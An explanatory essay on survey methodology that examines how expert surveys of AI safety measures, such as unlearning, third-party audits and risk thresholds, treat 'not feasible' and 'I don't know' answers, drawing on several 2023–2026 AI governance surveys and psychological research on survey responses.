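# "Not feasible" and "don't know" answers in expert surveys on AI safety measures

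## Asking experts about AI safeguards that are still unproven

Expert surveys on AI safety measures ask specialists how well particular safeguards, such as auditing a new model, filtering its output or changing how engineers train it, would reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Researchers also call these measures mitigations or interventions. The specialists answer on a rating scale, and some questionnaires add "I don't know" for people who cannot give a rating. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) also offered "not feasible", for a measure that nobody can implement robustly because the scientific or technical understanding is not mature enough. Anyone who uses the ratings has to decide how to interpret the responses of experts who gave none.

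Such surveys are useful to regulators, who must choose measures before anyone has outcome data. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the European AI Office had until May 2025 to develop codes of practice for the companies that build the largest models. No data existed to settle which measures belonged in a code. In November 2024, Uuk and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed figures on changes in incident rates, the cost of the measures, and concrete safety outcomes.

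Governments face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the overall effectiveness of developers' safeguards as uncertain and added that companies often apply them inconsistently. For some harms, usable data may never arrive. If a measure aims to prevent an attack with an engineered pathogen, the number of such attacks will hopefully be zero with or without it, so a regulator could not tell from that number whether the measure works.

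Researchers ask people who know the field, a method called expert elicitation that other fields used long before chatbots became a concern. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, call it one of the only options for bringing scientific knowledge together when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. They acknowledge that critics have questioned its validity, as do Keune, Gutleb and colleagues (2012) in *We're only in it for the knowledge*, who still count it among the best options where knowledge is limited. The method produces organised opinion, which reflects experience if the experts have seen a measure work. When a measure has barely been used outside the laboratory, they have to extrapolate from theory, small experiments and what happened in other industries, and some will reasonably decline to rate it.

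### The scale and the panel

A common format is the five-point agreement scale, or Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Respondents rate a statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The points are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, though researchers often number them 1 to 5 and average them as if they were evenly spaced. The scale also does not measure how large an effect respondents expect. An expert who expects a filter to cut a risk by a tenth and one who expects it to cut the risk by half can both strongly agree that the filter would be effective.

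Analysts normally take the midpoint of the scale, usually "neutral", to mean that the expert weighed the statement and came down on neither side. But experts with no view at all may also choose it, and analysts cannot tell the two apart from the answer alone. Answers on the scale, including the midpoint, are substantive answers. "I don't know" and "not feasible" are off the scale and are non-substantive answers.

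Researchers who survey opinion on AI safeguards use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for their expertise. A random sample of the public, as in an opinion poll, would be almost useless because most people have never had reason to form a view on these safeguards. Uuk and colleagues compiled their list from people who had written key papers, peers' recommendations and their own professional networks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of which AI risks are most severe, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also let people nominate themselves, but required every participant to have at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Because participants are not chosen at random, the results have no ordinary margin of error. The percentages describe the panel, and how well they describe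 the wider field depends on who chose its members.

Surveys may also ask experts about measures outside their field. Uuk and colleagues recruited specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination, and asked all of them about every measure. An expert on elections may know nothing about techniques for editing a neural network. Saeri and colleagues addressed this problem by having participants rate severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for risks they knew something about. They still included a "Don't know" answer on the scales for who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for it.

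The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, through which 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. A low rate is a problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues are. The response rate also counts experts who complete the survey as having responded, even if they answer "I don't know" to a third of the questions.

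In a Delphi study, researchers survey the same experts several times so that they can reconsider their answers after seeing the group's, which a single questionnaire doesn't allow. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October they showed participants histograms of the group's ratings and the anonymized reasons behind them, and let everyone revise their answers. They repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for participants to defer to the most eminent person on the panel, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. For some questions, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median (the middle rating) and more than 60% falling exactly on it.

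Over repeated rounds, an expert who had missed a result may learn of it from a colleague's comment and replace a "don't know" with a rating. But the rounds cannot provide evidence that nobody has, even if the panel converges on a rating for an untested measure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which measures would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study for that.

### Seven measures

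In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, some of the same researchers (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) counted 831 measures in 13 frameworks from 2023 to 2025. They also found that people use the same name for different measures. "Red teaming", roughly attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can involve different actors, methods and ideas of how the exercise lowers a risk. Two experts who disagree about a measure may therefore have different measures in mind, so questionnaires need descriptions as well as labels.

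Seven measures raise different questions about feasibility. Their descriptions in the table follow Uuk and colleagues, except for the safety case, which follows the clearer account by Bengio and colleagues.

| Measure | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) screening | The developer checks who a customer is before giving access to a model with very high potential for misuse, or to a user who produces large amounts of output. |
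| Unlearning | Engineers alter a model to remove a specific harmful capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen. |
| Safety case | The developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A regulator can use it in deciding whether to allow a release. |
| Pre-development risk assessment | Before training a new model, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do and assesses the risks on that basis. |
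| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Before releasing a model, the developer assesses foreseeable misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities. The findings inform the decision to release. |
| Third-party audit | A government or an independent body gets access to the model before release and judges how safe it is. |
| Risk threshold | A regulator or standards body sets a limit on a model's risk or capabilities. The company monitors its models against the limit and prepares to halt development and deployment at once if one of them crosses it. |

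These measures depend on scientific research to different degrees. A company can borrow procedures from banks to check its customers' identities. Forecasting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet is a research problem, and so is showing that a capability has been removed from a model rather than made harder to access. A risk threshold is easy to write down, but its usefulness depends on whether the available tests can show if a model exceeds it.

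### One row of a questionnaire

Uuk and colleagues presented each measure with a small grid, which had one row for each of four kinds of risk and seven possible answers in every row. With 27 measures, that came to 108 rows for a respondent who rated everything. For unlearning, the row on weapons and public health looks like this:

| Unlearning would effectively reduce: | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neutral | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | I don't know | Not feasible |
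| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

In the instructions, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Respondents are asked to assume that the law requires the measure, companies execute it well and a competent regulator oversees it. They can answer "I don't know" if they are unfamiliar with the measure or otherwise cannot make an informed judgement. If they think the science is too immature for robust implementation, they can answer "Not feasible" and are asked to explain why in a comment.

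If a survey doesn't offer "I don't know", a scholar of elections who has never read a paper on unlearning can guess, tick "neutral", leave the row blank if the software allows it, or abandon the questionnaire. If she guesses, she may well favour the measure, because people in doubt tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. If she ticks "neutral", an analyst will count her as having weighed the matter. Either answer gives the regulator an opinion she doesn't hold.

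A similar problem arose in a survey on flame retardants. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, Ravnum, Zimmer and colleagues (2012) invited 34 specialists to rate their confidence in current knowledge about two of these chemicals on a five-point scale from "very high" to "very low". The experts objected that they had missed a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", and they considered the distinction very important. Without that box, a toxicologist who knew the literature was thin and a chemist who had never looked at the toxicology might both tick "very low", and both answers would count as a 1 in the averages.

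Removing the "not feasible" option causes trouble for a different kind of respondent, such as a machine-learning researcher who has tried several unlearning methods and watched the capability come back each time. "I don't know" would be false, since he knows a good deal. The rating scale doesn't fit his view either, because the instructions tell him to assume that companies execute the measure well. If he accepts that assumption, he should probably agree with the statement, because a model that has truly lost its knowledge of pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. If he rejects it because nobody can execute unlearning well at present, he should disagree. Two researchers with the same view of the science could therefore give opposite ratings, depending on how literally each took the instruction. Neither rating would show that the obstacle was the state of the science,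 which a regulator needs to know when choosing between requiring a measure and funding more research.

Adding a "not feasible" option loses some information, because respondents mark only one circle in this kind of row. An expert who chooses it for unlearning can't also rate how much unlearning would help if someone got it to work. The survey records that opinion only if the expert writes it in the comment box.

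## What "not feasible" and "don't know" can mean

An expert may answer "I don't know" to a question about third-party audits because she has never read about them, because she has read a great deal and found the evidence mixed, or because she is tired and wants to finish the survey. The recorded answer is the same in each case, so an analyst can only tell these reasons apart by studying how respondents get from reading a question to marking an answer.

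### From question to answer

In 1984 the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information from memory, making a judgement and selecting a response. His essay opens *Background Papers*, a collection by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues on what psychology and survey research could learn from each other. He had household interviews in mind, where a person might have to work out whether a visit to the doctor fell within the past two weeks. An expert rating a safety measure goes through the same steps, and difficulty at any of them can lead to a "don't know" answer.

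An expert may answer "don't know" because she doesn't understand what she is supposed to rate. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, one measure would give auditors access to an interface for retraining the model, "or further appropriate technical means". One reader might picture a week of tests by a consultancy, and another a government laboratory that can inspect everything. Some participants said they wanted scenarios that matched a measure to a specific threat, such as a non-state group retraining a model for malicious purposes. The paper's table of measures also gives "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" the same description, about telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions. This is probably a copying error, but if it was also in the questionnaire, participants had good reason to be unsure what a safety case was.

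If she understands the question, she searches her memory. Donald Norman, another psychologist, proposed in 1973 that people who find nothing on a topic say "don't know" at once, while people who find something must examine it before concluding that it isn't enough. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey reported experiments in 1981 that supported this, with some "don't know" answers coming quickly and others slowly. An expert who answers "don't know" slowly has some relevant knowledge that the survey doesn't record.

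The judgement is harder for some experts than for others. Tourangeau distinguished opinions that people already hold from those they form on the spot. Someone with no settled view draws on whatever comes to mind, perhaps a slogan or a single example, and may answer differently next week. A specialist has more to draw on, but some of it may conflict. Respondents to the 2024 survey valued the independence of outside auditors but also pointed out that many risks have no standard tests for an auditor to run. An expert who can't weigh one against the other may tick "don't know" out of ambivalence. When researchers have asked members of the public why they said "don't know", few mentioned a lack of information and more mentioned ambivalence. Lack of information is probably a more common reason among experts who have to rate measures far outside their own field.

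Finally, she has to fit her judgement to the answer options. She may expect audits to reduce a risk slightly and hesitate between "neutral" and "somewhat agree". People also differ in how sure they want to be before they give a rating, so one expert may give a rating while another with the same knowledge and hunch answers "don't know".

Respondents can also cut the process short. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018), Tourangeau still found his model useful but thought it neglected people's motivation and the social side of answering. People are tempted to save effort on a questionnaire with more than a hundred rows, and someone invited as an expert may be embarrassed to admit that she has no opinion. She can tick "neutral" instead, which survey researchers call a hidden "don't know". People who care about a subject may be especially prone to this,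 because they feel they ought to have a view.

### Who or what is uncertain

In a 1976 paper, Clyde Coombs and Lolagene Coombs asked whether a "don't know" reflects an ambiguous item or an uncertain respondent. The pattern of answers gives some indication. If one expert ticks "don't know" for 15 of 27 measures that her colleagues rate without trouble, she probably lacks knowledge that they have. If half the panel ticks it for one measure and hardly anyone does for the others, its description may be unclear.

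The second pattern could also arise when the description is clear but nobody knows the answer. Counting ticks won't show whether the description was unclear or the answer unknown. A researcher would have to reword the description and see whether the answers change, or ask a few experts to explain in their own words what they were rating. *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989) offers a statistical approach for questions with two substantive answers. Its models sort respondents into unobserved groups and allow for "don't know" answers from people who have no opinion, who waver, who misunderstand the item or whose view is close to the line between the two options. A panel of 76 experts, the number who completed the 2024 survey, would provide little data for such a model.

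Respondent ignorance is when an expert lacks knowledge that others in the field have, and field ignorance is when nobody has it yet. Psychologists who study memory can create both on purpose. In *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch showed people a video and then asked questions, only some of which the video answered. They point out that "don't know" may express uncertainty or be a clear statement about what is in a person's memory. If the video never showed the colour of a car, "don't know" is the correct answer. The experimenters could tell which questions had answers because they had the video. In AI safety, people have to use the same incomplete literature both to answer a question and to judge whether it can be answered.

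People who know the literature well enough to see what is missing are best placed to report what the field does not know, but they may give the same answer as people who have never read any of it. Uuk and colleagues' instructions used "I don't know" for both groups.

The table adds some other states of mind that an analyst might confuse with ignorance. The comments are invented.

| Reason | What the expert might write | What a researcher could do |
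| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent ignorance | "I study elections and have never read about unlearning." | Ask someone who has. |
| Field ignorance | "I know the studies, and none of them measured this." | Report the gap, so that someone can fund the research. |
| Refusal to guess | "I suspect it would help, but I can't defend that." | Ask for a rating together with a level of confidence. |
| Unclear item | "How much access does the auditor get?" | Rewrite the description. |
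| True midpoint opinion | "It would prevent some harm and make companies careless about the rest." | Count it as a rating. |

Even without comments, the number of "don't know" answers to a question can indicate how confident the other respondents were. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) compares 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The share of "don't know" answers to a question explained about half the variation in the other respondents' average confidence in their answers. If the same holds for expert panels, when many experts answer "don't know" about a measure, those who do rate it are likely to be less sure of their ratings, and an analyst who drops the "don't knows" loses that information.

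Unlike "don't know", "not feasible" is a claim about the state of the science. Whether a measure is feasible is also a separate question from how much it would help. An expert may be certain that companies can check their customers' identities but have no idea how many attacks this would prevent. She may also be certain that nobody can yet permanently remove a capability from a model, but have a fairly clear idea of how much doing so would help.

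### Kinds of infeasibility

In ordinary speech, people also call a measure infeasible if it costs too much, if nobody could enforce it or if no parliament would vote for it. Uuk and colleagues asked only about immature science, but their respondents' comments on the measures, which the paper summarises, also cover other issues.

In data curation, a company filters dangerous material out of the text it uses for training. Respondents objected that the amount of data is vast and that filtering it is laborious. A large enough budget would solve that, so the objection is mainly about cost. Some also pointed out that a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text, which more staff would not prevent.

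Respondents often saw enforcement as the obstacle to restricting fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. A company can control what customers do with a model on its own servers, but once it has published the model for download, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain it. Respondents also doubted that companies can reliably recognise dangerous training data when a customer submits it, which is a doubt about the science itself. Several worried that a company assessing its own model's risks before release would be too lenient. That is a reason to have someone else do the assessment, but it is little evidence about whether good tests exist.

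A measure may also be feasible for only some risks. Respondents thought that pre-release assessments would work better for weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which are concrete enough to test for, than for gradual effects on democracy. They made a similar distinction for unlearning, because engineers might target specific knowledge about pathogens, but bias is spread throughout a model. In the grid, an expert could rate unlearning for weapons and tick "not feasible" for discrimination. An analyst who reduces the four rows to one verdict per measure loses these differences between risks.

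Experts who agree that the obstacle is scientific may still disagree about how long it will last. One respondent argued that a model's capabilities are not cleanly separable. An expert who believes this may doubt that unlearning will ever work well, while one who thinks the methods are just new may expect it to work in a few years. Both could tick "not feasible", but only the second would be likely to recommend more research on unlearning. In an earlier pilot of the survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people how effective measures would be over the next five years, but the main question had no time horizon.

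The wording of a measure also affects which objections count as reasons to call it infeasible. Uuk and colleagues described unlearning by its result, "removing specific harmful capabilities", but described harmlessness training mostly by the techniques engineers apply, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies plainly can carry out harmlessness training, although many respondents noted that users can get around it, so an expert who thinks it fails will probably give it a low rating rather than answer "not feasible". An expert who thinks unlearning fails has grounds to say that nobody can do it. Part of the difference in "not feasible" votes between measures may therefore come from the descriptions.

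### If the measure were well executed

Respondents in the 2024 survey had to assume that companies would execute each measure well. For a mature measure, this simply rules out laziness and bad faith. But if nobody knows how to carry out a measure reliably, "well executed" can mean either that companies do the best anyone currently can or that they achieve the measure's purpose. A well-executed audit could then be one that uses today's tests competently or one that finds the dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone could disagree that the second kind would reduce risk.

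Uuk and colleagues told participants to imagine a comprehensive and well-executed version of every measure. An expert who thinks good execution is impossible can tick "not feasible". If he gives a rating instead, it depends, as with the unlearning researcher, on whether he accepts the premise. Comments from the pilot suggest that some participants didn't. One dismissed ethics reviews because of recent events at OpenAI, and another objected that a rule requiring two people to approve critical decisions fails if nobody has vetted them properly. In the main survey, several respondents complained of significant "ifs" behind the effectiveness of the measures, and Uuk and colleagues concede that assuming good execution may have made the results too optimistic.

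A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that companies can implement a measure robustly, and E the reduction in risk if they do. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, then

expected benefit = p × E

Imagine a scheme for reporting incidents, with p = 0.9, that would prevent 2 of every 100 expected incidents. Imagine also a new training method, with p = 0.3, that would prevent 6. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 incidents for the reporting scheme and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the training method. An expert who holds exactly these beliefs could still compare the two measures in very different ways, depending on how he reads the question:

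| How the expert reads the question | Reporting scheme | Training method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that it works | 2 | 6 |
| Allow for the chance that it fails | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Go by the most likely outcome | 2 | 0 |
| Tick "not feasible" if failure is more likely than success | 2 | no rating |

Across the rows, the training method comes out far ahead, level, far behind or missing, even though the expert's views are the same in each. The confusion would be worse on a five-point agreement scale, because he might "somewhat agree" in any row with a number above zero.

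A regulator who saw only that both measures score 1.8 would also miss how differently they respond to further work. Making the reporting scheme certain to work would raise its expected benefit only to 2, while research that doubled the training method's chance of success to 0.6 would raise its expected benefit to 3.6. There is a strong case for requiring the reporting scheme now and paying for research on the training method.

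The formula overstates the expected benefit of measures that may fail, because a failed measure can do harm. A participant in the pilot worried that restrictions on deepfakes would create "a false sense of security", and respondents to the main survey feared that risk assessments could become "security theatre". If a failed attempt leads to one extra incident because people relax, the expected benefit becomes p × E − (1 − p) × 1. That gives 1.7 for the reporting scheme and 1.1 for the training method, which were equal under the original formula.

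The obvious remedy is to ask two questions: how likely a measure is to be implemented robustly, and what effect it would have if it were. This makes the questionnaire longer, and each question still needs a "don't know" option because an expert may be unable to answer one or both.

### Whether to offer these answers

Without an "I don't know" option, people who have no opinion may invent one. *Including Don't know answer options in brand image surveys improves data quality* (2014) supports this for consumer research, where people mostly used the option when they could not answer. But the option may also let people who could work out an opinion avoid the effort, a concern that *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* supports with experiments on household surveys. Both concerns apply to expert surveys. Experts know more than the public, so more information is lost if they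 skip a question, but they also face technical items on which a guess could be worthless.

In Uuk and colleagues' survey, answering "not feasible" took extra effort because it came with a request for a comment. A tired expert who doubted that unlearning works could avoid writing one by ticking "I don't know" or "somewhat disagree". The number of "not feasible" answers may therefore understate how many experts had doubts about the science. It could also overstate those doubts if people use the answer for measures they consider expensive or unenforceable. The answer's main advantage is still that it lets experts say plainly that a measure isn't ready.

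Experts may also choose an answer to make a political point or to influence the result. *What do we know about "don't knows"?* argues that "don't know" can be a political statement, and that people may use it to express how they relate to science. In a survey meant to inform regulation, an employee of an AI company who dislikes audits could call them "not feasible" because that looks more respectable than opposing them. A campaigner for strict rules might give a generous rating to a measure she considers immature, for fear that answering "not feasible" would give companies an excuse not to adopt it. Uuk and colleagues' results do not show whether anyone did this. Anonymity would not prevent it, because these experts would be trying to influence the total.

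Researchers could settle some of this by randomly offering "I don't know" to half of a panel, then asking everyone the same questions again some weeks later. If the extra ratings from the half without the option stayed the same and resembled specialists' ratings, the option had been hiding real opinions; if they changed at random, it had been keeping noise out of the data. Response times would help distinguish quick "don't know" answers from considered ones, although an expert might answer quickly from either lack of knowledge or boredom.

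*The effect of probing "don't know" responses on measurement quality and nonresponse* reports an experiment in which interviewers pressed some people who had said "don't know" for an answer. This cut the number of "don't know" answers by about half, but the new answers were often weaker measures of what the researchers wanted to know. The problem was worse for attitudes than for beliefs about external facts. A judgement about whether a safety measure works is closer to a belief about facts, so pressing experts for a rating might do less harm.

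For "not feasible", researchers could also ask every expert to estimate p and E and to choose the main obstacle from a list that includes cost and enforcement. If the experts who ticked "not feasible" put p at around 0.1 and chose immature science as the obstacle, while everyone else put p much higher, a regulator could take the answer literally. If the two groups gave similar values of p, and those who ticked "not feasible" mostly chose cost or worked for companies that would have to pay for the measure, a regulator should not treat their answers as a judgment about the science.

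## How other AI expert surveys handled the same problem

Other researchers who surveyed AI experts between 2023 and 2025 dealt differently with the problem that Uuk and colleagues tried to solve with "not feasible". Some offered only "I don't know", some let experts skip subjects outside their field, and some asked about feasibility in a separate question. One of these surveys ranks risks and another ranks research topics, but either design could work for safety measures too.

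### "I don't know" as the only way out

In April and May 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce risk. AGI here means AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts answered, 25 of whom worked at these companies. Each rated up to 50 practices from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree") or answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues excluded the "I don't know" answers from the averages but included them in the total when calculating percentages.

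The experts rarely answered "I don't know". The paper's counts add up to 98 such answers out of 2,285, or about 4%, and 41 of them were about five practices.

| Practice | "I don't know" | Midpoint | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopting an enterprise risk management framework | 13 of 51 (25.5%) | 11.8% | 1.0 |
| Notifying the people a model will harm before releasing it | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 16.7% | 0.9 |
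| Letting researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 7 of 39 (17.9%) | 7.7% | 0.7 |
| Notifying other labs before releasing a model | 6 of 38 (15.8%) | 28.9% | 0.4 |
| Complying with information security standards | 7 of 51 (13.7%) | 2.0% | 1.5 |

Enterprise risk management is a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents didn't know what it was. The survey statement named two frameworks as examples, but the researchers suspected that these were unfamiliar too, and wrote that they should have described the idea more accessibly. They also thought the examples in the statement on security standards were too specific. Companies in other industries use both practices, and a professional risk manager could have answered easily. The high "I don't know" rates therefore seem to reflect respondents' lack of knowledge,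 and are very weak evidence of how mature the practices are.

The statement on notifying affected people contains no jargon, so unfamiliar terms don't explain the answers to it. Perhaps respondents couldn't picture how a company would do it. For example, a company about to release a general-purpose chatbot would find it very hard to list the people it will harm. But this is a guess, since the questionnaire had no place for respondents to give their reasons.

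The same gap makes it hard to interpret the lowest average in the survey, 0.4 for notifying other labs. Of the 38 people who answered, 17 chose either the midpoint or "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues thought that respondents might have considered the practice undesirable or infeasible, but could not tell which. If respondents considered it infeasible, the researchers suspected that they were too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day, which might mean that labs already warned each other, though the researchers conceded that it could be a coincidence. Some respondents may instead have thought that emailing a competitor would be technically easy but legally risky. While the survey was open, the researchers held an online workshop for the people they had invited, and participants listed antitrust concerns among the obstacles to practices that require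 companies to cooperate.

For 18 of the 50 practices, nobody answered "I don't know". One of these was risk assessment before training, although the researchers found no public information that any lab was doing it. Respondents could be this sure because they only had to say what companies *should* do. An expert can favour outside audits without having any idea how often an audit would catch a dangerous model. Some statements were also worded so that respondents didn't have to judge how mature a technique was. One said that companies should implement "state-of-the-art" techniques for safety and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). Of the 51 respondents, 49 agreed, but they could have done so even if they thought the state of the art was poor.

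The questionnaire seems to have missed a problem that came up in the workshop. Participants named the lack of appropriate criteria for model audits and for tests of dangerous capabilities as an obstacle to establishing best practices. In the survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should carry out both, and only one answer across the two statements was "I don't know". The median time for the whole survey was 11 minutes, or 13 to 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many of the optional ones a person answered. At that pace, respondents hardly had time to consider whether anyone knows how to do a practice well, as well as whether it sounds sensible.

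### Putting the ignorance into the statement

Jonas Schuett also led a larger survey in autumn 2024, with researchers from the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy programme. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same rating scale and again added only an "I don't know" option. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They could skip any of the 98 statements, which covered thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, its risk or its capabilities.

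The five statements with the highest "I don't know" rates were all about how many thresholds there should be. The highest rate was 13.7%, for having at least two tiers of thresholds for training computation. The published percentages probably understate the true rates. All five correspond to whole numbers of people out of 161, but only 114 to 120 people responded to these statements. If 161 was the denominator, 22 people answered "I don't know" to the two-tier statement, which is nearly a fifth of those who responded to it.

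Several participants commented that the best number of thresholds depended on the context. An expert who thinks so knows quite a lot about the question, but the scale had no "it depends" option, and both "I don't know" and the midpoint are poor substitutes. Three of the five statements with the highest "I don't know" rates were also among the five with the most midpoint answers. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges had the highest midpoint share in the survey, 32.2%. Those answers probably came both from people who saw a use for numerical and verbal thresholds and from people who had no opinion.

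Schuett and colleagues had a better way to record what the field doesn't know: they wrote it into some of the statements that experts rated. One said that it was still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which levels of capability, and its average rating was 1.13. Another said that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk made it hard to set and apply risk thresholds. It averaged 1.23, about the same as a similar statement about the limits of model evaluations. An expert who agrees with such a statement is saying that nobody knows, which an analyst can't confuse with "I don't know." However, the statements covered whole classes of methods, so the ratings don't show which measures the experts had in mind.

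Responses to another statement show why researchers shouldn't treat a judgement about the science as a judgement about policy. The panel rated the claim that, because current methods for estimating risk are unreliable, companies should not follow a strict rule such as never releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold. The average response was 0.00. People could have disagreed because they trusted the methods or because they wanted a strict rule anyway. The second reason was probably common, since the panel broadly accepted that reliable methods were lacking. Similarly, an expert who answered "not feasible" in Uuk and colleagues' survey was not necessarily against requiring the measure.

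Some participants rejected the premise of the questions. The researchers never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool for governing AI, and four participants complained that fixed answers were too restrictive for anyone who disagreed with the survey's assumptions or terms. Someone who considers risk thresholds meaningless can't say whether there should be one or two of them. Answering "I don't know" would be untrue, and disagreeing with both statements would look like support for some other number. The researchers allowed written comments and ran a public consultation with open questions alongside the survey. One of the consultation's 45 participants objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

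### Statements left blank

When statements are optional, answers can be missing even if nobody chooses "I don't know". In the 2023 survey, 20 of the 50 statements were optional, and 12 to 15 of the 51 respondents skipped each one. For most of these statements, blanks were far more common than "I don't know" answers. Fifteen people skipped the statement about notifying affected people and another eight answered "I don't know", so its average is based on 28 people, just over half the respondents.

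In the threshold survey, the number of answers fell from about 160 per statement at the beginning to about 112 at the end.

| Position in the threshold survey | Answers per statement |
| --- | --- |
| First question (8 statements) | 158 to 161 |
| Second question (6 statements) | 147 to 150 |
| Fourth question (9 statements) | 129 to 131 |
| Seventh question (13 statements) | 114 to 120 |
| Last question (5 statements) | 112 to 114 |

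The number of answers fell as the questionnaire went on. Statements within the same question differed by at most six answers, even when some were much harder than others, so most of the missing respondents had probably quit the survey rather than skipped statements they couldn't answer. The largest difference was in the question about how many thresholds there should be, which also had the highest "I don't know" rates, so a few people may have skipped statements there because they had no answer.

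Blanks of this kind are weak evidence about the science, but they change which experts are answering. About a third of the participants had stopped answering by the end, and nobody knows whether they held the same views as those who continued. A researcher who wants to compare the first measure on a list with the last could show each expert the measures in a random order, which would spread the missing answers evenly across them.

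### Experts who rate only what they know

Saeri and colleagues had experts rate only the risks they knew about, which avoided many "don't know" answers from people outside their field. The 272 experts could choose from 24 kinds of risk. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, while 163 claimed expertise in the lack of transparency in AI systems.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, split their subject even more finely, into 105 research areas in 20 categories. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to find out which technical research on AI safety and security most deserved funding. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. They could answer "I don't know", and the instructions encouraged them to skip any area they didn't know well enough.

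This kind of screening makes the remaining "don't know" answers more informative. If an expert answers "don't know" about a subject she chose as her own, it is less likely that she personally lacks the knowledge, and more likely that the answer isn't known in the field or that the question is unclear. Screening also spares people the embarrassment of repeatedly admitting that they have no opinion. But experts choose their own fields, and a confident person may claim more of them than a cautious one with the same knowledge.

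Screening also leaves few people to rate each item. Of the 515 researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited, 53 took part, and they produced 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per research area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped areas with two or fewer ratings on either of their two questions. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow, which a company would need for a pre-development risk assessment, ranked first. Three people rated its importance, all giving it 5 out of 5, and four rated its tractability, so at least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance 3, the area would have dropped to a tie for fourth.

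Dropping the areas with few ratings makes sense statistically, but it works against neglected subjects. Few experts will feel qualified to rate a problem that hardly anyone studies, so it disappears from a ranking meant to guide funders. O'Brien and colleagues noticed in their early data that some categories had few responses, and invited another 45 experts in those categories. They also listed the excluded areas, so readers can at least tell a missing rating from a low one.

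People who have spent years on a subject may also think too highly of it. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written key papers in each research area, and 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. The team took this as a strong signal for funders, but people rating their own research were unlikely to call all of it unimportant or intractable. In a survey of safety measures, a measure's inventors would probably be the least likely to answer "not feasible", although they would also know the most about its flaws.

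Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that experts may be especially worried about the risks they study, but one of their results suggests otherwise. They asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to name the three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24. When only the experts who knew that risk rated its severity, it ranked twentieth. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the specialists were hardly more worried about overreliance than everyone else.

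Comparisons between items are also less certain when each item has its own panel. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, with sensible precautions in place, at 12% for both environmental harm and dangerous AI capabilities. The first figure came from a pool of 34 experts and the second from a pool of 120, and the two groups may have had different ideas of what counts as likely.

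### Probabilities in place of "don't know"

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of each risk by distributing 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who is unsure can spread her points widely instead of choosing between a rating and a non-answer. If she expects substantial harm but can't rule out a disaster, she might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic", whereas an agreement scale would let her choose only one option.

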